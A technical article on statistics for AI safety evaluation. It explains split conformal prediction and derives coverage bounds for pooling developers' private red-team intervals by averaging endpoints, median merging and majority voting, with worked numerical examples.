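# Conservatively valid intervals for safety metrics pooled from AI developers' private evaluation data

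## Split conformal prediction and the problem of private test data

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put a range around a prediction and guarantee how often the range will contain the true value. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the "split" version, which needs less computation, in 2002. The guarantee holds for any predictive model, even an inaccurate one, under one fairly weak assumption about the data.

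Split conformal prediction might help evaluate AI safety when developers do not want to share their test results. Each developer could calculate an interval from its own data and release only the interval, and somebody else could merge the intervals into one. But the guarantee applies to one interval calculated from one data set. It is not obvious how much of the guarantee still holds after merging, especially when the private test sets differ in size and kind.

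### Three developers and one interval

Suppose three AI developers have each red-teamed a chatbot. Testers wrote prompts intended to elicit harmful answers, and graders gave each answer a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 100. An outsider, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, has a new prompt and wants a single interval for the harm score its answer would get. The developers refuse to share their results, if only because a list of successful attacks is itself dangerous.

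The outsider sends the new prompt to all three developers, and each replies with the lower and upper endpoints of its interval. Each developer's prompts, answers, grades and predictive model stay private. The outsider then acts as the combiner and merges the three intervals. *Combining Prediction Intervals on Multi-Source Non-Disclosed Regression Datasets* (Spjuth, Carrión Brännström and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar arrangement, called Non-Disclosed Conformal Prediction (NDCP), in which the number of items behind each interval also stays secret. An earlier paper, *Aggregating Predictions on Multiple Non-disclosed Datasets using Conformal Prediction* (Spjuth, Carlsson and Gauraha, 2018), gave the example of drug companies, each with a valuable database of tested compounds.

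With one developer, the outsider's interval is for the harm score of that developer's chatbot on one new prompt of the same kind as the developer's own. It is not for the average harm score or the share of prompts that succeed. With three developers, it is harder to say whose chatbot the interval is about and which population the new prompt comes from.

### How one developer builds its interval

Take the first developer alone. It chooses a miscoverage level α, the probability of a miss that it will tolerate, so that α = 0.1 goes with a 90% interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the split method in steps that come to the following:

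1. Split the graded prompts at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to fit a predictor, which takes a prompt and returns a predicted harm score ŷ. Any method will do, from a straight line to a neural network.
3. Run the predictor on the second part, the calibration set, which has n items. For each item calculate a nonconformity score, a number that is large when the outcome fits the prediction badly. The usual choice is the absolute error |y − ŷ|.
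4. Sort the n scores and find the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean "round up".) Call this score q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
5. For the new prompt, release the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Say the developer has 40 graded prompts and keeps 20 of them for calibration. The 20 absolute errors, in order, are 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0, 3.8, 4.1, 5.2, 5.9, 6.6, 7.4, 8.3, 9.0, 10.2, 11.5, 12.7, 14.1, 16.8, 19.5 and 27.2. For α = 0.1 the position is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, and the 19th smallest error is 19.5. If the predictor gives the new prompt a harm score of 34, the developer releases the interval from 14.5 to 53.5. Other choices of α give other intervals from the same errors:

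| α | Position k | Half-width q | Interval around 34 | Coverage if no two scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17 | 14.1 | 19.9 to 48.1 | 17/21 ≈ 0.810 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 19.5 | 14.5 to 53.5 | 19/21 ≈ 0.905 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 27.2 | 6.8 to 61.2 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
| 0.04 | 21 | infinite | the whole scale | 1 |

Twenty scores are too few to support an interval with coverage much above 95%. At α = 0.04, the method uses the 21st smallest score, which does not exist, so the only safe interval is the whole scale.

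The guarantee fails without the n+1 in step 4. Using n instead would set the half-width to the error that 90% of the calibration items do not exceed, which is the 18th smallest, 16.8. That interval would cover a new prompt with probability 18/21, or about 0.857, which is less than the stated 90%.

Releasing the interval in this example also reveals the developer's prediction for the prompt, which is the midpoint, and one of the developer's private calibration errors, which is exactly the half-width.

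The intervals are valid even if the predictor is inaccurate. A useless predictor produces large errors, which give a large q and a wide interval. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even scores made of random noise would give valid but useless sets. The choice of score therefore matters for how informative the intervals are. With the plain absolute error, every prompt gets an interval of the same width, which is wider than necessary for some prompts if they are much easier to predict than others. Dividing each error by an estimate of how noisy that kind of prompt is gives narrower intervals where the predictor does well and wider ones where it does badly. The same proof of coverage applies to both scores.

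### Why the interval covers with probability at least 1−α

The proof compares the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ with Sₙ₊₁, the score that the new prompt would have if someone graded the answer. The interval contains the true harm score exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, so coverage depends on where Sₙ₊₁ ranks among the calibration scores.

We first assume that no two of the n+1 scores are equal. If the calibration items and the new item are of the same kind and arrived in no particular order, then the new item's score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank from smallest to largest. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) uses the same fact. The chance that the new score is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1).

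It remains to connect this with q, which comes from a list of n scores and not n+1. If the new score exceeds q, then at least k calibration scores lie below it and its rank in the full list is at least k+1. If the new score does not exceed q, then at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it and its rank is at most k. So the interval covers exactly when the new score has rank k or less, and

P(the interval covers) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

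Ties among the scores can only raise the coverage. At least k of the n+1 scores are always no larger than the k-th smallest of them. The new score behaves like one picked at random from the list, so it has at least a k/(n+1) chance of being that small. If k is larger than n, the interval is infinite and always contains the new value.

The argument assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the n calibration items and the new item leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. This makes every rank equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed bank of prompts, although those are not independent. The proof does not require normally distributed data or a large sample.

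Since step 2 comes before the ranking, exchangeability has to hold given the data used to fit the predictor. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this follows if the fitting items, the calibration items and the new item are all exchangeable together. The calibration items must not influence the predictor. In one exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst with two ready-made models picks the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, then builds the interval from the same set. This choice biases the calibration errors slightly downward but not the new item's error, so the guarantee no longer holds. An evaluation team could easily make this mistake.

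Exchangeability is also lost if the new prompt differs in kind from the old ones. If testers have since discovered a better attack, its score will tend to rank near the top of the list. The probability of a miss is then the probability that the new kind of prompt produces an error above 19.5, which the theorem does not bound.

Exchangeable items all have the same distribution. If the new prompt were exchangeable with the first developer's items and also with the second's, the two developers' items would have to share a distribution. When their distributions differ, the theorem can apply to at most one of those two developers' intervals, so an outsider with three intervals cannot rely on it for all of them.

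### How far coverage can exceed 1−α

A guarantee of "at least" would be worth little if the method reached it by producing enormous intervals. Lei and colleagues proved a bound in the other direction, which was new at the time. If the scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero, then

1−α ≤ P(the interval covers) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator of k/(n+1), so coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1). With 20 calibration items the excess is at most 1/21, or just under five percentage points, and with 1,000 it is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

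Harm grades are often whole numbers, which makes ties between scores common. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for ties by adding the probability that the new score ties with some calibration score. This term can be large. If a predictor always guesses the grade correctly, for example, every score is 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point and coverage is 100% whatever the value of α. Coverage can therefore exceed the nominal level even when intervals are narrow, while a bad predictor needs wide intervals just to reach that level.

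### Intervals as sets of p-values

There is a second way to write the same interval, and some of the methods for combining sources start from it. Pick any candidate harm score y for the new prompt and ask how odd it would look next to the calibration data. Its conformal p-value is

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least |y − ŷ|) / (n+1).

A small p-value means that few calibration items had an error as large as the one this candidate would imply. In the example, with ŷ = 34, a candidate of 50 implies an error of 16. Three of the 20 calibration errors are at least that large, so p = 4/21 ≈ 0.19. A candidate of 55 implies an error of 21. Only one calibration error is at least that large, so p = 2/21 ≈ 0.095.

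The interval at level α is the set of all candidates whose p-value exceeds α. If p(y) ≤ α, then at most α(n+1) − 1 calibration scores equal or exceed |y − ŷ|, so at least (1−α)(n+1) scores are strictly below it. Because the number of scores is whole, at least k scores are below |y − ŷ|, which is therefore greater than q. Each step also holds in reverse. In the example, 50 is inside the 90% interval and 55 is outside, which agrees with the endpoint of 53.5.

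As a statement about a test, coverage means that the true harm score gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) states the theorem in this form ("inductive" is the older word for "split"). *Conformal Prediction*, a review by Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), describes a smoothed p-value that gives tied scores, including the new item's own, a random weight between 0 and 1. With this smoothing, the probability of a miss is exactly α.

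An interval exposes only one of the private calibration errors, but releasing the p-values of all possible candidates would expose every error, because p(y) jumps at each one. The smallest possible p-value, 1/(n+1), would also reveal the size of the calibration set. With a yes-or-no outcome there are only two candidates, and so only two p-values to release. Spjuth and colleagues treated this case in 2018.

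### What the probability averages over

The 90% in a 90% conformal interval is its marginal coverage, which is an average over random draws of both the developer's calibration set and the new item.

The calibration set is the easier of these to overlook. Before the developer draws its 20 calibration prompts, the chance that the resulting interval covers a new prompt is at least 90%. Once it has drawn them, q is fixed, and the interval covers whatever fraction of new prompts has errors below q. An unlucky draw of easy prompts gives a small q, and the developer's intervals will then miss too often for as long as it uses that set. A larger n makes such a draw less likely.

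Coverage is averaged over new items, so it can be lower for some kinds of item than for others. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a 95% range for the effect of a drug. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Vovk gives a milder example, in which an overall error rate of 5% is 10% for men and 0% for women. In red-team data, the rare prompts may be the ones that matter. If 80% of prompts are routine and the interval always covers them, it can miss half of the other 20%, the novel attacks, and still be a correct 90% interval.

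Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual prompt. Vovk proved a version of this, which Barber and colleagues restate: if a method covers with probability 1−α at each input value, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input value that individually has probability zero.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: coverage of at least 1−α within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They proved that no method does much better than running an ordinary conformal interval at the stricter level αδ. For 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, that means using a 99.5% interval for everyone, and a developer would need at least 199 calibration items for split conformal prediction to give a finite interval.

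A developer can also choose categories of prompts in advance, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and calibrate each one separately. Vovk shows that the guarantee then holds within each category. Every category needs enough items of its own, at least nine for a 90% interval and many more for a stable one.

### Two meanings of "conservatively valid"

The phrase "conservatively valid" runs through this literature, and authors use it for two quite different things.

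In the theoretical papers, conservative validity is a property that has been proved. Zeni and colleagues call a predictor exactly valid if, under any distribution of the data, its probability of error equals α, and conservatively valid if that probability does not exceed α. They quote the theorem that every conformal predictor is conservatively valid if the data are exchangeable. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) has nearly the same definition. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also gives a stronger one, which requires the misses in a sequence of predictions to be no worse than a series of independent misses would be. All three definitions concern probabilities, not experimental results.

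The papers on NDCP use "conservatively valid" to describe an observed frequency. Spjuth and colleagues wrote in their 2018 abstract that the method "produces conservatively valid predictions". Their evidence is a calibration plot, a graph of the actual error rate against the permitted one, in which the actual rate does not exceed the permitted rate between 0 and 0.5. They acknowledge that the method is "less valid overall" and that this is a known issue that needs more research. The 2019 abstract also uses "conservatively valid", based on a single data set about the strength of concrete, split at random 100 times. When the data were divided into equal random parts, merged split conformal intervals at a nominal 95% covered between 96.4% and 96.7% of the test items.

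These results are respectable, but they describe coverage on only one data set, divided in one way. They do not provide even a weak guarantee for other data sets, where the same merging rule might cover only 90%. The theorem, by contrast, holds for every exchangeable distribution. Spjuth and colleagues themselves noted in 2019 that most methods for combining p-values carry no guarantee, because the combined p-values need not have the uniform distribution that the proof requires.

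The paper's experiment shows how much the two meanings can differ. The individual sources used split conformal prediction, for which the theorem holds, but their 95% intervals covered only 91.2% to 94.5% of the test items. The merged intervals, for which the paper offers no theorem, covered more than 95%. Random splits of one data set are exchangeable by construction, and over 100 repetitions a shortfall of three or four points is too large to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the software departed from the standard procedure, perhaps by leaving out the n+1 correction or by tuning the model on calibration items, though the paper does not discuss this.

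*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) notes that the theorem's guarantee depends on exchangeable data and on software without coding errors, so testing the coverage remains important. In one of the experiments reproduced in the paper, the observed coverage of split conformal intervals was slightly below the nominal level. An observed frequency can expose a broken assumption or a bug, but it cannot replace a proof. This difference matters a good deal to outsiders, who cannot repeat the check because they will never see the private data. It is safer to keep "conservatively valid" for the theorem and to call the frequency "observed coverage".

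## What the pooled interval is meant to cover

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage for the harm score of one new answer. An insurer who asks three developers for their "pooled failure rate" needs an interval that covers that rate instead. An interval can be conservatively valid for one of these targets and almost certain to miss the other, so the combiner has to choose a target before anyone can judge whether the interval is valid.

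### Four possible targets

Suppose K developers each test a chatbot on prompts from a population of their own, and developer k's chatbot fails on a share p_k of that population. (A failure might be any answer with a harm score above 50.) A combined interval could have any of four targets:

- the score of the next test item, such as the harm score of one chatbot's answer to one new prompt
- the average failure rate, w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K, with stated weights that are not negative and add up to 1
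- the failure rate of the worst developer, which is the largest p_k
- the failure rate of a developer outside the pool, which needs an assumption about how that developer resembles the others

The weights describe a mixture of the developers' prompt populations. The average failure rate is the probability that an answer is a failure if we pick developer k with probability w_k and then draw a prompt at random from that developer's population. We could know this probability exactly and still not know whether the next answer will be a failure.

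Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they combine trials. *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* sets out three approaches. A common-effect analysis assumes that every trial has the same true effect. A fixed-effects analysis lets the effects differ and estimates a weighted average of them. A random-effects analysis treats the trials as draws from a larger population and estimates its mean. The common-effect and fixed-effects analyses use the same formulas for the estimate and its standard error, so a reader cannot tell from the result which target the analyst intended. The names are not much help either, because "fixed-effect" and "fixed-effects" are easy to confuse, as *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* warns.

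Split conformal intervals are meant to cover the next item's score. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) used them to forecast a composite quality score for 50 AI agents. They recalculated the score every hour from benchmark results, adoption figures, online sentiment and development activity. When they forecast the score a day ahead, their 80% intervals contained the actual score 81% of the time.

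A safety metric is usually a rate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a mean failure rate of about 14.4% across all models and prompts in one round of tests modelled on standard safety benchmarks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the share of unsafe responses with a 95% Wilson interval, a common approximate interval for a proportion. For several developers, the natural pooled metric is the weighted average of their rates.

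The developers would also have to define a failure the same way. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* has one rate that counts only the responses containing an answer to judge, and another that counts all prompts. If one developer reported the first rate and another reported the second, the average of the two would be hard to interpret.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

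A prediction interval is for a random outcome, such as the next harm score, while a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown number, such as a failure rate. Both can be labeled "95%", but they behave differently as the data grow.

With 20,000 calibration prompts instead of 20, the developer whose 90% interval ran from 14.5 to 53.5 would know the 90th percentile of its errors much more accurately. But the interval would still have to be wide enough to cover about 90% of new errors, so more data would not shrink it to a point. A confidence interval for the chatbot's average harm score does keep shrinking as prompts are added. Hoeffding's inequality, explained below, gives a 95% interval with a half-width of about 30 points for 20 prompts and about 1 point for 20,000.

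The difference is clearest when the outcome is pass or fail. A prediction set for the next answer can then contain "pass", "fail", both or neither. If a chatbot fails on at most 5% of prompts, the set containing only "pass" has at least 95% coverage. The set is the same whether the failure rate is 5% or one in a million, although an insurer would care about that difference. If the chatbot fails on 20% of prompts and nobody can tell in advance which ones, a 95% set usually has to contain both outcomes, which makes it uninformative. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, concludes that covering the outcome is not a meaningful goal when pass/fail labels are noisy, and that it makes more sense to estimate the probability of a failure.

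This does not work well for individual prompts. Barber proved that if an interval covers the failure probability of a new prompt for every possible distribution, it must also cover the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, with the same guaranteed probability. This result applies to populations in which no single prompt has a positive probability. Suppose every prompt has a failure probability of 0.5. However much data there is, the interval can never shrink toward 0.5, because it must still cover outcomes of 0 and 1. However, a developer can get a narrow interval for p_k, the average failure rate over a whole population of prompts, without assuming anything about the distribution of prompts.

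### A fixed benchmark or all similar questions

"The developer's failure rate" could still mean the rate on the prompts in the test set or the rate on all prompts of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make this distinction for accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

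Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, while generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark might have contained other questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on that benchmark is always 50%, with no sampling error, but another set of problems might have had more that it could solve.

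Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The obvious analysis, which treats a model's 495 runs as independent trials, typically gave an interval that was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on those 99.

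AI 800-3 compares two ways of estimating accuracy. The "regression-free" way averages the question scores. The other fits a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which makes the chance of a right answer depend on the ability of the AI model and the difficulty of the question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a population. In its common form, for model i and question j,

log(chance right / chance wrong) = abilityᵢ − difficultyⱼ.

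The report applies both methods to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's accompanying announcement, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A GLMM can also separate inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. The models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about small tables and the other about logical fallacies. They were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions.

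The narrower intervals depend on the GLMM describing the data well. An evaluator can check some of its assumptions, but the coverage still depends on the model's distributional assumptions. The regression-free approach is therefore safer for a pooled interval that should be conservatively valid. The combiner also has to tell all the developers which of the two rates to report. For insurance or regulation, this would normally be the generalised rate, since users will also enter prompts that are not in the test set.

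### An interval for the average rate

Once each developer has an interval for its own failure rate, combining them takes a few lines. Let α denote the fixed miscoverage level for the final interval.

1. Each developer computes a confidence interval from L_k to U_k that misses p_k with probability at most α/K.
2. The probability that at least one of the K intervals misses is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is K × α/K = α. This is the union bound, also called the Bonferroni inequality.
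3. So with probability at least 1−α, every interval is right at once: L_k ≤ p_k ≤ U_k for all k.
4. Whenever that happens, multiplying each line by w_k and adding them up gives Σ w_k L_k ≤ Σ w_k p_k ≤ Σ w_k U_k.

The combiner averages the lower endpoints and the upper endpoints separately, using the stated weights, and the resulting interval covers the average failure rate with probability at least 1−α.

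Each interval only has to be valid for its own developer's p_k, so the developers can have test sets of different sizes and different distributions. The samples need not be independent of one another, so two developers can take some of their prompts from the same public collection. Because step 3 does not involve the weights, the guarantee holds for every set of weights simultaneously, including weights that the combiner picks after seeing the intervals.

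Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, trace this idea to a 1991 method by Wright for yes-or-no data. They prove a version for election audits, where California counties have to sample their ballots separately. Their version assumes independent samples, which makes the correction very slightly smaller. With three developers and α = 0.05, each interval may miss with probability 0.01695 instead of 0.01667.

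The proof requires each developer to draw its test prompts at random from the population it names and to count every result. If a developer leaves out embarrassing failures, its interval is for the failure rate of whatever is left. If testers keep adjusting their prompts until one causes a failure, the results are not a random sample of any population, and p_k has no clear meaning. A developer could also meet both requirements but choose an easy population. The combined interval would still be valid, but a low average failure rate might then reflect easy tests rather than safe chatbots.

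For step 1 the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality. If p̂ is the observed failure rate among n independent items, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ h) ≤ 2 exp(−2nh²).

Setting the right-hand side to α/K and solving for h gives the half-width

h = √( ln(2K/α) / (2n) ).

The developer releases the interval from p̂ − h to p̂ + h, cut off at 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any failure rate. The Wilson interval's coverage can drop below the nominal level, so averaging Wilson intervals would give only an approximate guarantee.

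Repeated runs complicate the choice of n. Suppose a developer runs 400 prompts five times each and gets 2,000 answers. For the failure rate on those 400 prompts, it can use n = 2,000, since the runs are independent once the prompts are fixed. For the rate on all similar prompts, it should average the five results for each prompt and use n = 400. With K = 3 and α = 0.05, the half-width is 0.035 for n = 2,000 and 0.077 for n = 400.

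### Three developers with very different rates

Suppose three developers have true failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, and test sets of 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 prompts. The weights are equal, so the average failure rate is 9%. For α = 0.05, each interval may miss its developer's true rate with probability 0.05/3, and the logarithm in the formula is ln 120 ≈ 4.79. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each observed rate equals the true one.

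| Developer | Failure rate | Prompts | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.035 | 0 to 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 to 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.193 to 0.207 |

The lower endpoints average (0 + 0.035 + 0.193)/3 ≈ 0.076, and the upper endpoints average (0.055 + 0.065 + 0.207)/3 ≈ 0.109. The combined interval, [0.076, 0.109], contains the true value of 9%.

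Equal weights are only one option. A combiner could weight each developer by the number of prompts it tested, which is what happens if everyone simply puts their results in one heap. Meta-analysts often weight each study by its precision, meaning one divided by the variance of its estimate. These choices change the target as well as the interval:

| Weights | Developers 1, 2 and 3 | Average failure rate | Averaged endpoints |
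|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 9.0% | 7.6% to 10.9% |
| By precision | 0.16, 0.34, 0.50 | 12.0% | 10.8% to 13.4% |
| By number of prompts | 0.03, 0.16, 0.81 | 17.0% | 16.1% to 17.9% |

All three intervals are correct, though the last two do not overlap. Weighting by test-set size makes the pooled failure rate depend on how much each developer tests. If developer 1 tested 200,000 prompts instead of 2,000, the size-weighted failure rate would fall from 17% to 5.6% without any chatbot becoming safer. Weights based on something outside the test sets, such as each chatbot's share of users, avoid this problem.

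### What the averaging costs in width

The interval [0.076, 0.109] is much wider than it needs to be. If the three samples are independent, the average of the observed rates has a standard deviation of 0.0014. The interval extends more than nine standard deviations in each direction, so its coverage is practically 100%. Spertus and colleagues call this kind of construction "unnecessarily conservative", partly because it bounds each developer's rate separately when only the weighted sum matters.

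Some of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible variance even when failures are rare. If the developers used exact binomial intervals instead, the averaged endpoints would be about [0.085, 0.096], with the same guarantee and no assumptions beyond independent pass/fail results.

Averaging also adds up the half-widths as if every developer's error might go in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, has a formula that takes advantage of this. For pass/fail results the half-width becomes

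√( (ln(2/α)/2) × Σ w_k²/n_k ),

which is 0.011 in the example, for an interval of [0.079, 0.101]. This requires independent samples, and the combiner has to know every developer's observed rate and sample size.

The Hoeffding intervals may already reveal each developer's observed rate and number of test prompts. The midpoint of an interval is the observed rate, and the half-width h determines the number of prompts n, because n = ln(2K/α)/(2h²). In the example, the combiner could work out that developer 2 tested 10,000 prompts and developer 3 tested 50,000. It could not do this for developer 1, because that interval is cut off at zero. Developers who want to hide the size of their test sets would have to widen their intervals or round them outwards, which keeps them valid.

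*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares combining separate intervals for each group with computing a single interval from data drawn directly from the target mixture. With K equally weighted groups and equal amounts of data in each, the combined interval is at least √K times as wide as the single one. For Hoeffding intervals at the 95% level, the factor is about 2 with three developers and about 4 with ten. Separate intervals do let an analyst report each group's result and change the weights later. If developers refuse to share individual results, the single interval may not be available anyway.

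### Why the medians miss

Median merging, the rule in the 2019 version of NDCP, takes the median of the lower endpoints and the median of the upper endpoints. In the example these are 3.5% and 6.5%, so the merged interval is developer 2's interval, which does not contain 9%.

The merged interval can reach 9% only if at least two upper endpoints are 0.09 or more. Developer 3's always is, so developer 1 or developer 2 would have to observe a failure rate about 11 standard deviations above its true rate. The merged interval's coverage of the average rate is therefore essentially zero, even though all three input intervals are valid. Larger test sets would make the problem worse, because the merged interval would converge to 5%.

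The median rule assumes that all the intervals have the same target. If more than half of them contain that target, the merged interval does too. Here the three intervals have different targets. Majority voting, which keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals, makes the same assumption. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) requires each set to cover the same quantity c, which may be a fixed parameter or a random outcome. A majority vote among the three developers would give [0.035, 0.055], which also misses 9%.

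The merged interval does cover the median developer's failure rate. When every developer's interval contains its true rate p_k, the median lower endpoint is at most the median p_k, and the median upper endpoint is at least the median p_k. If each of the K intervals has level 1−α/K, the merged interval therefore covers the median rate with probability at least 1−α. The median is a legitimate target but a strange one for safety. If developer 3's failure rate rose from 20% to 90%, the merged interval would stay the same, while the average rate would rise from 9% to over 32%.

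A regulator who worries about developer 3 might prefer the worst developer's rate as the target. If every interval contains that developer's true rate, the largest p_k lies between the largest lower endpoint and the largest upper endpoint, which are 0.193 and 0.207 in the example. Turner and Grünwald (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, construct intervals for the smallest or largest effect across groups, and suggest them for cases where data are scarce or very unevenly spread.

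An upper limit on the worst rate needs even less widening, because each developer can use a one-sided limit at the full level α, without dividing by K. Some developer has the highest true failure rate, even if nobody knows which. If that developer's limit is at or above its true rate, so is the largest of all the limits, whatever the others report. In the example, the largest limit is 20.5%.

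## Proofs for combining intervals that share one target

In the last example, median merging and majority voting missed the average failure rate because each developer's interval had a different target. Both rules do much better when the intervals share one target. Suppose five developers have each red-teamed the same open-weight chatbot with prompts from the same population. An outsider sends all five a new prompt, and each replies with a 95% interval for the harm score of the chatbot's answer. The target could also be a fixed number, such as the chatbot's failure rate on that population of prompts.

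Let c be the target and K the number of intervals, and assume that each interval contains c with probability at least 1−α. Most of the bounds need no other assumption, so the developers can use different predictors and some of their data can overlap.

### Unions, intersections and averaged endpoints

The union keeps every value that lies in at least one interval. It covers c whenever the first developer's interval does, so its coverage is at least 1−α even if the other intervals are not valid. This helps when the developers' distributions differ. However, one developer with a poor predictor can widen the union to most of the scale.

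The intersection keeps only the values that lie in every interval. It misses c if any interval does, which by the union bound has probability at most Kα. Five 95% intervals therefore guarantee only 75% coverage, and twenty guarantee none. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because if no two of the five intervals ever miss together, their 5% miss rates add up to exactly 25%.

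Averaging the endpoints has the same weak guarantee. If all K intervals contain c, so does the averaged interval, which gives coverage of at least 1−Kα. But one wrong interval can make the averaged interval miss c. Suppose the true harm score is 30, four developers report 20 to 40, and the fifth reports 80 to 100. The averaged interval runs from 32 to 52 and misses 30. The intersection is empty. The union contains 30 but also everything from 80 to 100. A majority vote gives 20 to 40.

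*Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) describes the majority vote as a compromise between intersection and union, because a single interval that is too narrow or too wide has little influence on the vote. One interval that is too narrow can make the intersection too narrow, and one that is too wide can make the union too wide.

### Why a majority vote covers with probability at least 1−2α

Gasparin and Ramdas give a short proof, which goes as follows:

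1. Let M be the number of intervals that miss c. The expected value of M is the sum of the K miss probabilities, so it is at most Kα. Expected values add up in this way whether or not the misses are independent.
2. The vote keeps the values that lie in more than half of the intervals. It therefore misses c exactly when M ≥ K/2.
3. Markov's inequality says that P(M ≥ a) ≤ E[M]/a for any quantity M that is never negative and any positive number a. This is because M is at least a with probability P(M ≥ a) and at least 0 the rest of the time, so its average is at least a × P(M ≥ a).
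4. Setting a = K/2 gives P(the vote misses c) ≤ Kα/(K/2) = 2α.

If K is odd, the vote misses only when M is at least (K+1)/2, so the bound improves to 2αK/(K+1). This is 1.5α for three developers and about 1.67α for five, and it approaches 2α as K grows. If K = 2, "more than half" means both, so the vote is the same as the intersection and has the same guarantee.

The same argument works for other thresholds. If the combiner keeps values that lie in more than a share τ of the intervals, coverage is at least 1 − α/(1−τ). Setting τ = 0 gives the union, with a guarantee of 1−α, and τ = 1 − 1/K gives the intersection, with 1−Kα. The combiner can also weight the developers unequally, with weights that sum to 1, and coverage is still at least 1−2α. But it must fix the weights before it sees the intervals. Picking the narrowest interval afterward reduces the guarantee to 1−Kα, because whenever any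 interval misses the target, it could be the narrowest one.

Gasparin and Ramdas also show that the majority-vote set is at most twice as large as the average input set and, when the inputs are intervals, never larger than the widest one. Half is the lowest threshold that guarantees the second bound. The vote can still produce several separate pieces instead of a single interval, or an empty set if the developers' intervals overlap too little.

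### The same bound for median merging

Median merging, the rule from the 2019 version of NDCP, always gives one proper interval. Gasparin and Ramdas prove a version of the bound for intervals of equal width. The following derivation extends their argument to intervals of any width.

If a value is below the median lower endpoint, at least half of the lower endpoints are above it, so at least half of the intervals exclude it. This also holds when K is even and the median is the midpoint of the two middle endpoints, because a value below the midpoint is below the higher of the two and therefore below at least K/2 endpoints. Likewise, at least half of the intervals exclude any value above the median upper endpoint. So if the merged interval misses c, then M ≥ K/2, and steps 3 and 4 of the proof apply unchanged. Median merging therefore has coverage of at least 1−2α, or 1 − 2αK/(K+1) if K is odd.

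The derivation also shows that the median-merged interval contains every value that wins a majority vote. The two rules agree if K is odd and all the intervals have at least one value in common. Otherwise the median-merged interval can be wider, but it can cover c when the vote does not. For example, if two of five intervals lie above c and one lies below it, the vote misses c. The medians cover it, because only two lower endpoints are above c and only one upper endpoint is below it. The medians miss c only if at least half of the intervals are wrong in the same direction.

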